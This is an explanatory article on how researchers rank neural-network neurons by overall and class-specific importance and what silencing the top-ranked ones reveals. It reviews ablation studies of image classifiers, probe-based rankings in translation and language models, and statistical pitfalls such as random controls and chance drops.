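# Ranking neurons by global and class-specific importance, and what silencing the top-ranked ones shows

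## How neurons are ranked and silenced

Neuron ranking orders the internal units of a trained neural network by how much each one matters, either to the network's overall performance or to a single label, such as "bedroom" in a program that sorts photographs by the kind of place they show. Researchers then silence the top-ranked units by replacing each one's output with a fixed number, usually zero, and record how much worse the network performs. Papers mostly call this ablation, a word from neuroscience, where experimenters damage a chosen piece of brain tissue and observe which abilities suffer. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, argued from that parallel that a method that had helped to map brains could also show where a network holds what it has learned.

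### Neurons, activations, labels and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights fixed during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its activation is the number there for a given input. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, define a neuron as one dimension of the output of any component, so a layer of the language model BERT has 768 of them. In networks that classify images, the unit is usually a convolutional filter, a small pattern detector that slides across the picture, and silencing it switches it off everywhere in the picture. The digit classifier that Meyes and colleagues studied has only 30 hidden neurons, whereas Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, has 348,160 in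 its feed-forward layers alone, according to Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*.

A label is the category to which an item belongs, such as 7 for a handwritten digit. When the network's task is to choose the label, papers often call the label a class. Accuracy is the share of test items that the network gets right, and class accuracy is the same share among the items of one class. The effect of silencing a neuron can be measured as an overall drop, which is the loss of accuracy over all test items, and as a class drop for each class, which is the loss of that class's accuracy. Some drops are negative, which means accuracy rose when the neuron was silenced.

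A researcher may want to know which neurons in a translation model encode whether a word is a noun, even though the model's output doesn't label parts of speech. The usual tool for finding information like this is a probe, a small separate classifier trained to predict the label from the model's activations. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) ran sentences through a trained translation model, recorded the activations for every word, and trained a linear probe to predict parts of speech and other properties from them. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the translation model may not use it.

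### The four steps

Most of the experiments follow one procedure.

1. Score every neuron for its importance, either to overall performance or to one label.
2. Sort the neurons from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Silence the k highest neurons, the top-k set, while the network processes test items.
4. Measure the loss of performance, and compare it with the loss after silencing k neurons picked at random.

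Researchers rank neurons using four kinds of scores. A probe-weight score, as *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (2023) defines it, is the absolute value of a neuron's weight in a linear probe that predicts a label. An activation statistic compares how strongly or how often the neuron is active on items with and without the label. Measured damage is the accuracy the network loses when researchers silence that neuron alone. Gradient attribution estimates the neuron's contribution to a prediction from the slope of the output with respect to the neuron's activation, without silencing anything.

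For example, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) uses an activation statistic called class selectivity. It is (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the neuron's mean activation on images of the class and b is its mean activation on all other images. A neuron with means of 3 and 1 scores 0.5. A neuron that is active only for the class scores 1, and one with equal means scores 0.

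Measured damage is the most direct of the four, since it records what the ranking should predict. It also takes a lot of computation, because each neuron requires a separate run over the test items, which means 30 runs for the digit classifier and a third of a million for Gemma 3 4B. Substitutes that take less computation are therefore appealing, and some need no test items. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) checks one such substitute by measuring how far the list of neurons with the largest weights agrees with the list of neurons whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

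Scores from different families can rank neurons differently, and even small changes within one family can reorder the list. Cavus and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a language model's answer was a hallucination (a statement without support in fact). They used two standard penalties on the probe's weights: L1, which pushes most weights to exactly zero, and L2, which spreads weight across neurons that behave alike. Depending on the set of questions, between none and a quarter of the neurons that the L1 probe selected were also in an equally sized set of top neurons under L2. The overlap seems to be low because many neurons behave alike. Of 22 selected neurons, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with some other neuron, and the L1 penalty keeps one member of such a group more or less arbitrarily. A neuron's absence from a top-k set is therefore weak evidence that it does not matter.

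A neuron's activations can contain information that the model does not use. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, tested this by comparing two rankings from probes with a simpler one, which adds up the differences between a neuron's mean activations for each pair of labels. The simpler ranking did not excel at finding neurons from which a probe could read the label. But when Antverg and Belinkov altered the top neurons inside the model, they found that the model used the simpler ranking's neurons more than the probes' choices. Altering neurons is the relevant test for what a model depends on.

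Sorting neurons by their individual scores may not find the ten whose joint removal does the most harm. Finding the best ten among BERT's 768 by brute force would mean trying about 2 × 10²² sets, and Antverg and Belinkov note that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient exact method is known. Sorting avoids this search but fails when neurons can compensate for each other. Meyes and colleagues found that silencing two units of their digit classifier together could reduce performance by more than the sum of the two separate losses. Zhou and colleagues instead silenced filters one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the remaining accuracy on a chosen class. In one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, removing five filters this way lowered class accuracy by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. A removal curve plots performance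 against the number of neurons silenced, in ranking order.

To silence a neuron, Dalvi and colleagues hold its activation at zero. Meyes and colleagues set all of a unit's incoming weights to zero, which has the same effect in their network. Some researchers instead replace the neuron's activation with its mean, and the choice between zero and the mean can change the result.

The random control is needed because silencing almost any neurons may do some harm. When Cavus and colleagues silenced nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B, accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. With nine random neurons from the same layers, it fell to 48.2 percent, so more than half of the 2.4-point drop might have come from silencing any nine neurons in those layers. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that silencing the most class-selective filters of ResNet-50,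 another image classifier, hurt overall accuracy less than silencing random ones. Without the random control, the loss from silencing the class-selective filters could have been taken as proof that they were important.

A good control also silences the same number of neurons in each layer as the ranked set does. When Meyes and colleagues removed a tenth of the filters from one layer of the image classifier VGG-19 at a time, performance dropped far more for two of the sixteen convolutional layers than for the rest. If the top-ranked neurons are in a fragile layer and the random ones are spread across the network, the comparison measures the effect of the layer as much as that of the ranking. The items used for ranking should also differ from those used for testing. Otherwise the ranking partly reflects chance patterns in one sample, and testing on that sample makes it look better than it is.

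### Three neurons, three classes

Suppose a network sorts items into three classes, each with the same number of test items, and researchers silence three of its neurons one at a time. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neuron silenced | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 9 | −3 | 2 |

When the classes are equal in size, the overall drop is the average of the class drops. Neuron A ranks first globally, with an overall drop of 6 points, ahead of B and C. But B ranks first for class 1, and C ranks first for class 2. Removing C also makes the network slightly better at class 3. All of these rankings are correct and come from the same nine class drops. They differ because the global ranking averages each neuron's drops across the classes, while a class ranking uses only the drops for that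 class.

Real networks contain neurons of all these kinds. In the digit classifier of Meyes and colleagues, silencing one unit lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 points and impaired recognition of many digits, while silencing another mainly lowered accuracy on the digit 1. There was also a mixed case, in which silencing a unit lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7 points. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) mentions two earlier studies in which removing neurons with class-specific features helped the network recognise an unrelated class.

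The more classes there are, the less silencing a neuron like B changes overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues worked with Places, a collection of photographs in 365 classes. If silencing B lowered accuracy by 15 points in one of 365 equally sized classes and had no effect elsewhere, overall accuracy would fall by 15 / 365, or about 0.04 points. With 200 test images per class, that is 30 fewer correct answers out of 73,000. Silencing neuron A, which lowers accuracy by 6 points in every class, would still lower overall accuracy by 6 points. Zhou and colleagues found a filter that was active for beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but accuracy fell by 15 points on bedrooms and by 23 on youth hostels.

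A global ranking depends on the mix of items in the test set as well as on the model. If class 1 supplied 80 percent of the test items and the other two classes 10 percent each, silencing B would lower overall accuracy by 12 points, and silencing A would lower it by 6. B would then lead the global ranking, even though the network had not changed.

### From class scores to a global ranking

Averaging is one way to combine class scores. It ranks the neurons A, B, C, and gives higher scores to neurons that matter moderately in every class. Gains in some classes also cancel losses in others, so C scores 2 despite a loss of 9 points in one class.

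The maximum instead scores each neuron by its largest drop in class accuracy. B now scores 15, C scores 9 and A scores 6, so A falls from first under the mean to last. Zhou and colleagues call this measure max class accuracy drop and use it to find filters with a large effect on at least one class.

A union pools the top neurons of every class. Dalvi and colleagues build their global ranking from probe weights this way, adding more neurons per label as the list grows. In the example, taking one neuron per class adds B for class 1, C for class 2 and A for class 3, with no order among them. If only one neuron were selected, it would be A under the mean and B under the maximum, but the union would need a tie-break.

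Because the global set is the union of every class's top neurons, it overlaps with the class-specific sets by construction, and this overlap is not evidence of how the network divides its work. Overlap becomes informative when the global score has a separate source, such as the measured overall drop, but a researcher still needs to know how many neurons two random sets of the same size would share. Antverg and Belinkov report that two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13.

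### Measuring both sets on both groups of classes

Comparing a global ranking with a class-specific one requires four measurements. Researchers pick a target class, silence the top k neurons in the global ranking, and record the drop on the target class and on the other classes. They then restore the network, silence the top k neurons for the target class, and record the same two drops. The results for class 1 in the example, with k = 1 and the mean as the global rule, are as follows.

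| Neuron silenced | Drop on class 1 | Mean drop on classes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A, top of the global ranking | 6 | 6 |
| B, top of the ranking for class 1 | 15 | 0 |

The lower right cell shows the off-class damage, which is the loss on other classes when researchers silence neurons ranked for one class. Here it is zero, and together with the 15-point loss beside it, this justifies calling B specific to class 1. For class 2, the lower row would show C, with a 9-point loss on class 2 and a 1.5-point gain on the other classes. Class 3 allows no comparison because A ranks first both globally and for that class, so the two rows would be identical. The same is true of class 1 if the global rule is the maximum, since B then ranks first in both lists. A full experiment adds a row for random neurons and reports how many neurons the global and class-specific sets share.

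Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, come close to this design. They took three models that answer questions about images and a set of questions tagged by country and language, such as Ireland and Irish. Using about half of the questions, they ranked neurons for each of 25 cultures by several activation statistics. They then silenced the top 1 percent for one culture and used the other half to test the model on that culture and on the rest. One of the statistics, their own score, measures how much more often a neuron is active for its top culture than for its second. When they used this score to choose neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, silencing them lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on the matching culture and by 0.6 points on the others. Silencing a random 1 percent lowered it by 0.2 points.

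Zhao and colleagues' results for LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B are a good argument for measuring the other classes. The largest loss on the matching culture, 4.43 points, came from silencing neurons chosen by a score that favors those active in few cultures. Random silencing reduced performance by only 0.5 points, so this score was the best selector by the two figures most papers would report first. But silencing the same sets also caused a loss of 4.44 points on the other cultures, which shows that the neurons mattered but were not specific to the culture for which they were chosen. Zhao and colleagues do not report results for a global set, which would show whether silencing the neurons ranked highest by overall importance harms performance on a given culture as much as silencing those ranked highest for that culture.

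Excluding shared neurons from the sets to be silenced can sharpen the contrast. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) excludes the neurons common to all its tasks, and the remaining sets mainly affect their own task. This is useful for steering a model, but it is weaker evidence about the original rankings because the excluded neurons are the ones that would have caused damage on other tasks.

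### Sensitivity and brittleness

All of these experiments measure sensitivity, which is how much a particular measure of performance changes when particular neurons are silenced. Each result therefore needs to be stated with both the measure and the silencing used. In the AlexNet layer that Zhou and colleagues tested, removing ten filters lowered accuracy on a class by more than 40 points when a search had selected the filters to hurt that class, but hardly at all when they were selected at random.

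The effect of silencing neurons depends on which ones are silenced, and it can also jump abruptly with their number. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four neurons in a language model and masks them in every combination. Masking any one, two or three of them did mild harm, from which nobody could have predicted the effect of masking all four. That raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

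Brittleness is a broader claim, that a model fails under small changes, and it means little until someone specifies the changes. Silencing experiments can support a claim that a model is brittle when particular neurons are deliberately removed. Four neurons are few, but searching for the four most harmful ones is different from a fault that strikes neurons at random. A reworded question or a grainy photograph is even less similar, because it alters the input and leaves every neuron working. Tests that change the wording or the photograph are needed to show that a model is brittle in those cases.

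## Single units in image classifiers: overall accuracy against class accuracy

In 2018 two groups of researchers silenced single units in image classifiers and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about units that respond mainly to one class. *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, by Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, reported that such units were no more important to a network than units that respond to many classes alike. Zhou and colleagues replied that removing one of them could badly damage the recognition of particular classes. The groups disagreed mostly because Morcos and colleagues measured the effect on all test images together, while Zhou and colleagues also measured the effect on the class that suffered most.

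### Selectivity and overall importance

The class selectivity index is the class score defined earlier, (a − b) / (a + b), computed for the class that activates the unit most on average. Each unit therefore gets one number between 0 and 1, whatever its preferred class.

The index can be low for useful units. Suppose a unit has a mean activation of 4 on five of ten classes and 0 on the other five. It separates the two groups perfectly, but its index is only about 0.38, because the four other classes that activate it raise b to 1.8. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged this kind of problem and repeated their analysis with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class and counts information about several classes. The results were similar.

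They tested a small network that classifies handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes). They compared each unit's selectivity with the rise in test loss after they set its activation to zero. Test loss measures error and also depends on how confident the network was. They summarised the relationship with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rank orders and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

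For the digit network, the correlation between selectivity and importance was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted importance. For the CIFAR-10 networks it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the ImageNet network, silencing highly selective units did no more harm than silencing unselective ones.

The correlation of −0.428 pools units from all layers. Selectivity rises with depth in these networks, and silencing a unit does more harm in an early layer than in a late one. Those two facts would produce a negative correlation even if selectivity had no bearing on importance within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, they found that early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. The result is good evidence that selectivity fails to predict overall importance, but much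 weaker evidence for the possibility, raised by Morcos and colleagues, that selective units are harmful.

### Sensitivity in networks that memorise

In the same paper, Morcos and colleagues also trained networks on data with some or all of the labels shuffled. A network could fit the shuffled labels only by memorising each image's label. They then silenced increasing numbers of units in random order. Networks that had memorised shuffled labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels. Adding random noise to the activations gave the same pattern.

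Their explanation is that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than learning a general rule. If more units are in use, a randomly chosen unit is more likely to be one the network needs.

This is a reason to be cautious about treating a steep removal curve as a sign that a network's units are meaningful. By that standard, the memorising networks would have the more meaningful units, although they have learned only a list of arbitrary answers. Sensitivity to removal shows that a network uses its units, but it doesn't show that those units help with new images. Morcos and colleagues had to score these networks on their training images, because no network can predict shuffled labels for images it hasn't seen. They also silenced units in random order, so the curves measure dependence on a typical unit and not the harm from silencing the top-ranked ones.

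The pattern also holds without shuffled labels. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on ordinary CIFAR-10 data and found that the five that did best on new images were less sensitive to silencing than the five that did worst. Across another 192 networks with varied training settings, the correlation between the area under the removal curve and test accuracy was 0.914. So among similar networks, those less sensitive to random silencing tend to do better on new images.

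The result also depends on how many units are silenced. Dropout is a training method that switches off a random share of units at each step, so that the network learns to work without them. Networks trained this way on digits, with either true or shuffled labels, lost little training accuracy until the share of silenced units exceeded the share switched off in training. Beyond that point, the networks with shuffled labels lost accuracy much faster. An experimenter who stopped at 10 percent of units might have judged both kinds of network equally robust.

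### The same units, scored by class

Zhou and colleagues worked mainly with AlexNet trained on Places. The bed unit described earlier is in its last convolutional layer. Removing it lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing another unit, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also reduced it for fountains and hot springs. More than half of the units in the last convolutional layer each lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed. In the three layers they plotted, removing a single unit never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1 point.

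Zhou and colleagues also compared selectivity with both kinds of damage. They found that silencing more selective units does less damage to overall accuracy, which agrees with the earlier finding by Morcos and colleagues. The reported correlation between selectivity and the overall accuracy drop is positive because the paper records a drop as a negative change. A loss of 2 points enters the calculation as −2, so a positive correlation means that the change gets closer to zero as selectivity rises. The correlation between selectivity and the maximum class drop is strongly negative, which means that silencing more selective units does more damage to their worst-hit class.

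| Relationship | Sign as Zhou and colleagues report it | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity and overall drop | Positive | Selective units do less damage overall |
| Selectivity and maximum class drop | Negative | Selective units do more damage to one class |

The L1 norm of a filter's weights, which is the sum of their absolute values, was the only attribute tested that was associated with greater damage on both measures. Engineers already used it to decide which filters to remove when shrinking a network.

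Both findings can hold because averaging over 365 classes dilutes a loss concentrated in a few of them. Silencing the bed unit lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points, which corresponds to class losses totaling roughly 73 points. Bedrooms and youth hostels account for 38 of those points, and the rest is the net effect on the other 363 classes. Selectivity can therefore predict the damage to one class without predicting the overall drop.

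When there are fewer classes, the drop in overall accuracy is closer to the drop in class accuracy. In the ten-class digit network of Meyes and colleagues, silencing the unit that mainly served the digit 1 lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. In Places, losing all accuracy on one class would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 points. Even the top unit in a global ranking can affect classes very unevenly. Silencing the most damaging unit in the digit network lowered accuracy by more than 80 points on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, but by less than 10 on each of four others.

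Meyes and colleagues trained 20 more copies of the digit network from different random starting weights. On average, the damage to accuracy on 1 and 4 varied a good deal with the unit silenced, while the damage to accuracy on 2 was more even. But individual networks departed from this pattern, so whether a class depends on a few units is partly due to chance in training, and a class-specific ranking from one network may not hold for another.

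Differences in training may also explain part of the 2018 dispute. Morcos and colleagues used batch normalisation, which rescales activations within each layer, in nearly all their convolutional networks, and found that it lowers selectivity. Zhou and colleagues did most of their work on an AlexNet without it. When they added it, the maximum drops in class accuracy shrank in every convolutional layer. Dropout in the last convolutional layer reduced the maximum drops there even more, but increased them in the layer before.

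### How large a drop chance can produce

The maximum class drop is the largest of several hundred class drops, so it reflects chance variation as well as real damage.

Suppose that silencing a unit has no real effect on any class, but changes the outcome for 20 of each class's 200 test images. Each change is equally likely to be a new error or a new correct answer. The expected drop in class accuracy is zero, but the net number of new errors has a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 images. Dividing by 200 gives a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. Among 365 independent class results, the largest drop is usually about three standard errors, so silencing the unit would appear to lower some class's accuracy by 6 or 7 points by chance alone.

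The figure of 20 is an assumption. With 40 changed outcomes per class, the largest drop would be about 9 points. ImageNet is a harder case, because Zhou and colleagues had only 50 test images for each of its 1,000 classes. If the same proportion of images, a tenth, changed outcome, all five changes would be from correct to incorrect in about one class in 32, so around 31 classes would show a drop of 10 points by chance.

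Losses of 15, 23 and 50 points on Places are well beyond this range. Chance is also an unlikely explanation when silencing a unit that responds to beds lowers accuracy on bedrooms and youth hostels. The claim that more than half of the units cause a drop above 10 points is less secure, because it depends on how many outcomes change when each unit is silenced. If two units have maximum drops of 5 and 6 points, their order probably means very little.

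Two other experiments by Zhou and colleagues suggest that the large maxima are mostly real. In one, they mixed a layer's units into an equal number of random combinations and silenced these one at a time. The maximum drops were smaller than for the original units, although taking the worst class biases both sets of results upward in a similar way. In the other, they trained a simple classifier on the units of three copies of AlexNet to predict which class each unit's removal would hurt most, and tested it on two further copies. Using only the units' selectivity for each class, it predicted the right class for 38 percent of units. Random guessing among 365 classes would be right about 0.3 percent of the time, though always predicting the most common answer would do somewhat better. Predictions this accurate would be very unlikely if chance usually determined the worst-hit class.

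The prediction was still wrong for 62 percent of units. Some of those errors may be due to noise in the maximum. Others may come from units that detect an object found in several classes, since the class that loses the most accuracy then need not be the one that activates the unit most.

### Choosing units on one set of images and scoring them on another

Zhou and colleagues measured every accuracy drop on the validation images, and they mention no separate set for choosing which units to remove. This matters most for the greedy search described earlier, because each step picks the unit whose removal lowers accuracy most on a set of images, and the drop is then measured on those same images.

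The bias could be large. If silencing any filter changed 20 of a class's 200 outcomes at random, the worst of a few hundred filters would lower accuracy by about 6 points by chance. Five such steps would lower it by around 30 points, about as much as the 28-point drop found in the search, and none of that loss would reappear on new images. This estimate probably overstates the bias, since many filters will change far fewer outcomes. But the random control doesn't rule the bias out, because it removes filters without searching for the ones that lower accuracy most.

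In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a classifier trained on the Places scene dataset. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a given class in the training images, then measured the effect of removing them on held-out images. For ski resorts, the four top-ranked units respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Silencing these four lowered class accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent, and silencing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5 percent. Overall accuracy fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

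These class accuracies are not on the same scale as those of Zhou and colleagues. Bau and colleagues tested whether the network could tell a given class from all the others, with the two sides weighted equally, so chance is 50 percent. If the network almost never mistakes another scene for a ski resort, removing 20 units cut the share of ski resorts it recognised from about 63 percent (an accuracy of 81.4 percent) to about 7 percent (an accuracy of 53.5 percent).

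The ski resort result extends to other classes. Across all 365 classes, silencing the top 20 units for a class reduced its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, close to chance. When Bau and colleagues instead kept those 20 units and silenced the other 492, class accuracy fell by only 3.6 percent on average. For ski resorts, silencing those 492 left class accuracy at 77.7 percent but reduced overall accuracy to 2.1 percent. The class effects that Zhou and colleagues reported therefore persist when different images are used for ranking and testing.

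The units that mattered to many classes tended to match recognisable concepts better than those that mattered to one class or none. The bed unit fits this pattern, since removing it lowered accuracy on both bedrooms and hostels. Many of these units may be better described as specific to an object than to a class. Morcos and colleagues said they did not measure selectivity for features such as objects, so their results leave this possibility open.

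Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, separated the selection of units from testing even further. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without labels, they used pictures from brain-imaging experiments to find groups of units that responded most to faces, bodies, scenes or written words. They then silenced one group at a time and measured how well a classifier trained on the network's output recognized the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

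Silencing each group hurt different classes. Across the 1,000 classes, the losses from silencing face units and scene units had a correlation of −0.21, and the average correlation between pairs of groups was 0.02. If all four groups had mainly supported recognition in general, silencing them should have hurt many of the same classes. But the groups were large. In one layer, more than a third of the units belonged to one of the four, so the experiment supports specialised sets of units but provides little evidence about any single unit.

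A stricter test would check whether the damage grows with selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose measuring the damage on images that contain the unit's preferred feature. For the bed unit, these would be all photographs with a bed in them, whatever their class. Leavitt and Morcos also propose comparing the unit with a weighted combination of units that responds to the same feature. If silencing the combination does more harm, the network relies more on the combination than on any one unit. The random combinations that Zhou and colleagues silenced are a weaker version of this comparison, since nobody had chosen them to respond to a particular feature.

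### Does a network need selective units?

All of these experiments remove units from a trained network. They can show what that network depends on, but not whether a network had to develop selective units to do the task. If removing a unit doesn't reduce accuracy, the network may not use that unit, or other units may carry the same information.

The trained VGG-19 network depended heavily on the filters in its two most sensitive layers, but it could relearn the task without most of the filters in either one. Meyes and colleagues silenced a quarter of the filters in one of these layers and then retrained the network. After one pass through the training images, it was within 1 percentage point of its original top-5 accuracy (the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses). They repeated the silencing and retraining until about 80 percent of the filters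 in that layer were gone, and accuracy was still less than 4 points below the original.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, tested the need for selectivity directly by changing how much of it a network develops. Training normally adjusts the weights to make a measure of classification error as small as possible. They replaced that measure with

loss = classification error − α × S

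where S is the average selectivity index, taken first within each layer and then across layers. A negative α penalises selectivity during training and a positive α rewards it.

In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, penalizing selectivity with α set to −1 reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy was about the same as without the penalty. Accuracy began to drop only when selectivity fell below about 0.10. A ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10 lost about 2 percentage points of accuracy when selectivity fell to a twentieth of its normal level. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, and at the strongest setting the ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25 percent.

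Under the penalty, selectivity could in principle move from single units into combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that, in general, these had also become less selective. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the selectivity they could recover from combinations hardly changed with the strength of the penalty. This exception matters because the bed unit and the ski-resort units all come from the last convolutional layer of a network. Leavitt and Morcos also left the output layer out of the penalty, since its units have to be selective to indicate a class.

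Their results are good evidence that image classifiers can work with much less selective single units than they usually develop. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because an ordinary AlexNet may depend on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even if another network could recognise them another way.

But if networks can do without selective units, it is odd that they develop so many. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* investigates why by tracking selectivity during training. In a ResNet-50, selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers but stayed high in the last group of layers.

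A strong penalty on selectivity in the early and middle layers (α = −20) clearly reduced final accuracy if it applied from the start of training. If it began between the end of the first epoch and the fifth, the network did almost as well as one without a penalty. When the experimenters lifted the early penalty after a few epochs, the network took more than 20 epochs to recover. So selective units seem to help a network start learning, and silencing them at the end of training would not reveal this. Alternatively, a penalty this strong may disrupt a network that has only random weights, whatever the penalty targets. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began.

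In the early and middle layers, removing the most selective filters reduced overall accuracy less than removing random ones, but in the last group of layers it reduced accuracy more. The penalty never applied to that group, so the experiment doesn't show that a network could do without selectivity there.

Selectivity also affects how well a network copes with altered images. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* summarises a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos, which found that networks trained to be more selective were better at resisting adversarial attacks (image changes designed to cause an error), while those trained to be less selective coped better with naturally occurring kinds of distortion.

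## Probe rankings in translation and language models

Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of a probe to rank a translation model's neurons for nouns, verbs and other part-of-speech tags. They needed the probe because a translation model does not output these tags, whereas an image classifier outputs the classes by which researchers rank its filters. They then tested the rankings on both the probe and the translation model, and the two tests gave different results about which neurons are important.

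### From probe weights to rankings

Dalvi and colleagues used recurrent translation models, which process a sentence one word at a time. The encoder, which processes the source sentence, had about 2,000 neurons. They trained the probe on the encoder's activations for the words of 20,000 sentences.

The probe has one weight for each combination of neuron and label. A label's score for a word is the sum of the word's activations, each multiplied by its weight for that label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

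P(label) = exp(score of that label) / sum of exp(score) over all labels

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

loss = −(sum of log P(correct label) over all words) + λ1 × (sum of absolute weights) + λ2 × (sum of squared weights)

The last two terms are the L1 and L2 penalties, a combination known as an elastic net. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ1 and λ2 to 0.00001, which lowered the probe's accuracy by only about half a point.

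To rank neurons for one label, they sort them by the absolute value of their weights for that label. Their global ranking covers all the labels together and grows in rounds:

1. Start with a small percentage p.
2. For each label, take the neurons with the largest absolute weights until they make up p percent of that label's total.
3. Pool these neurons across labels and append any new ones to the ranking.
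4. Raise p and repeat until it reaches 100.

Suppose a probe has two labels and four neurons, with these absolute weights:

| Neuron | Determiner | Noun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.5 |

At p = 30, neuron 1 is enough for determiners and neuron 2 is enough for nouns, so both enter the ranking. At p = 60, neuron 1 is still enough for determiners, but nouns also need neuron 3. Neuron 4 enters at p = 80. A label whose weight is spread over many neurons therefore adds more neurons to the ranking.

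Antverg and Belinkov objected that the algorithm gives every label an equal share of the ranking, even when one label has ten important neurons and another has two. The shares can differ, as the example shows, but the effect is similar because the percentages are relative to each label's own total. If all the determiner weights were ten times smaller, neuron 1 would still enter in the first round. Antverg and Belinkov instead average each neuron's absolute weights over the labels, which would put neuron 1 last in that case. They report that averaging worked better in early experiments, although the union ensures that every label is represented.

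Dalvi and colleagues also counted how many neurons it takes to reach 25 percent of a label's weight. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen, while question adverbs such as "when" took fewer than ten and the months of the year only a couple. They concluded that the model spreads information about open categories, which have many members, over more neurons. The counts depend on both the penalties and the model, so they are best compared within a single probe.

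### Testing the rankings on the probe

In the first test, Dalvi and colleagues kept the top 10 percent of neurons in the global ranking, set all other activations to zero, and passed the result to the trained probe. They repeated this with the bottom 10 percent, and also trained new probes on each set. The table gives the percentage of English part-of-speech tags that the probe predicted correctly.

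| Activations available to the probe | Original probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 93.5 | |
| Top 10 percent | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10 percent | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The score of 15.8 percent is close to the 14.3 percent the probe scored when the penalties were strong enough to make the activations useless to it. It presumably got 14.3 percent by giving every word the same tag. So the bottom neurons contributed almost nothing to the original probe. This is a weak test of the ranking, because the ranking sorts neurons by the probe's own weights, and removing the inputs with the largest weights will usually change the probe's predictions the most.

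A new probe trained on only the bottom 10 percent of neurons got 80.6 percent of tags right, so these neurons held a lot of information that the original probe had not relied on. Retraining reduced the top neurons' advantage from 54 points to 8.5.

Some of that information may be about the word's identity rather than its part of speech. Giving every word its most frequent tag is right 91.6 percent of the time, only 1.9 points below the full probe. Across three languages, several sets of labels and two kinds of model, the full probe did worse than this rule in two of twelve cases.

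The second kind of model was a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. Its retrained probes scored 85.8 percent with the top tenth of neurons and 62.4 percent with the bottom tenth, a gap of 23.4 points. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models distribute information more evenly, but add that the architecture could explain the difference. The language model processed text in one direction and the translation encoder in both, so with otherwise similar settings, the language model would have about half as many neurons and a smaller bottom tenth.

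### Ranking neurons without labels

Dalvi and colleagues made their other global ranking without labels. They divided the translation data into three parts and trained a separate model on each. They then scored each neuron in one model by the highest correlation between its activations and those of any neuron in the other two models. The idea is that networks trained independently on the same task will each develop the neurons that the task requires.

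They tested this ranking on the translation model itself, measuring quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. Silencing the top 50 neurons, or 2.5 percent, lowered the score by 15 to 20 points, compared with 0.5 points for the bottom 50.

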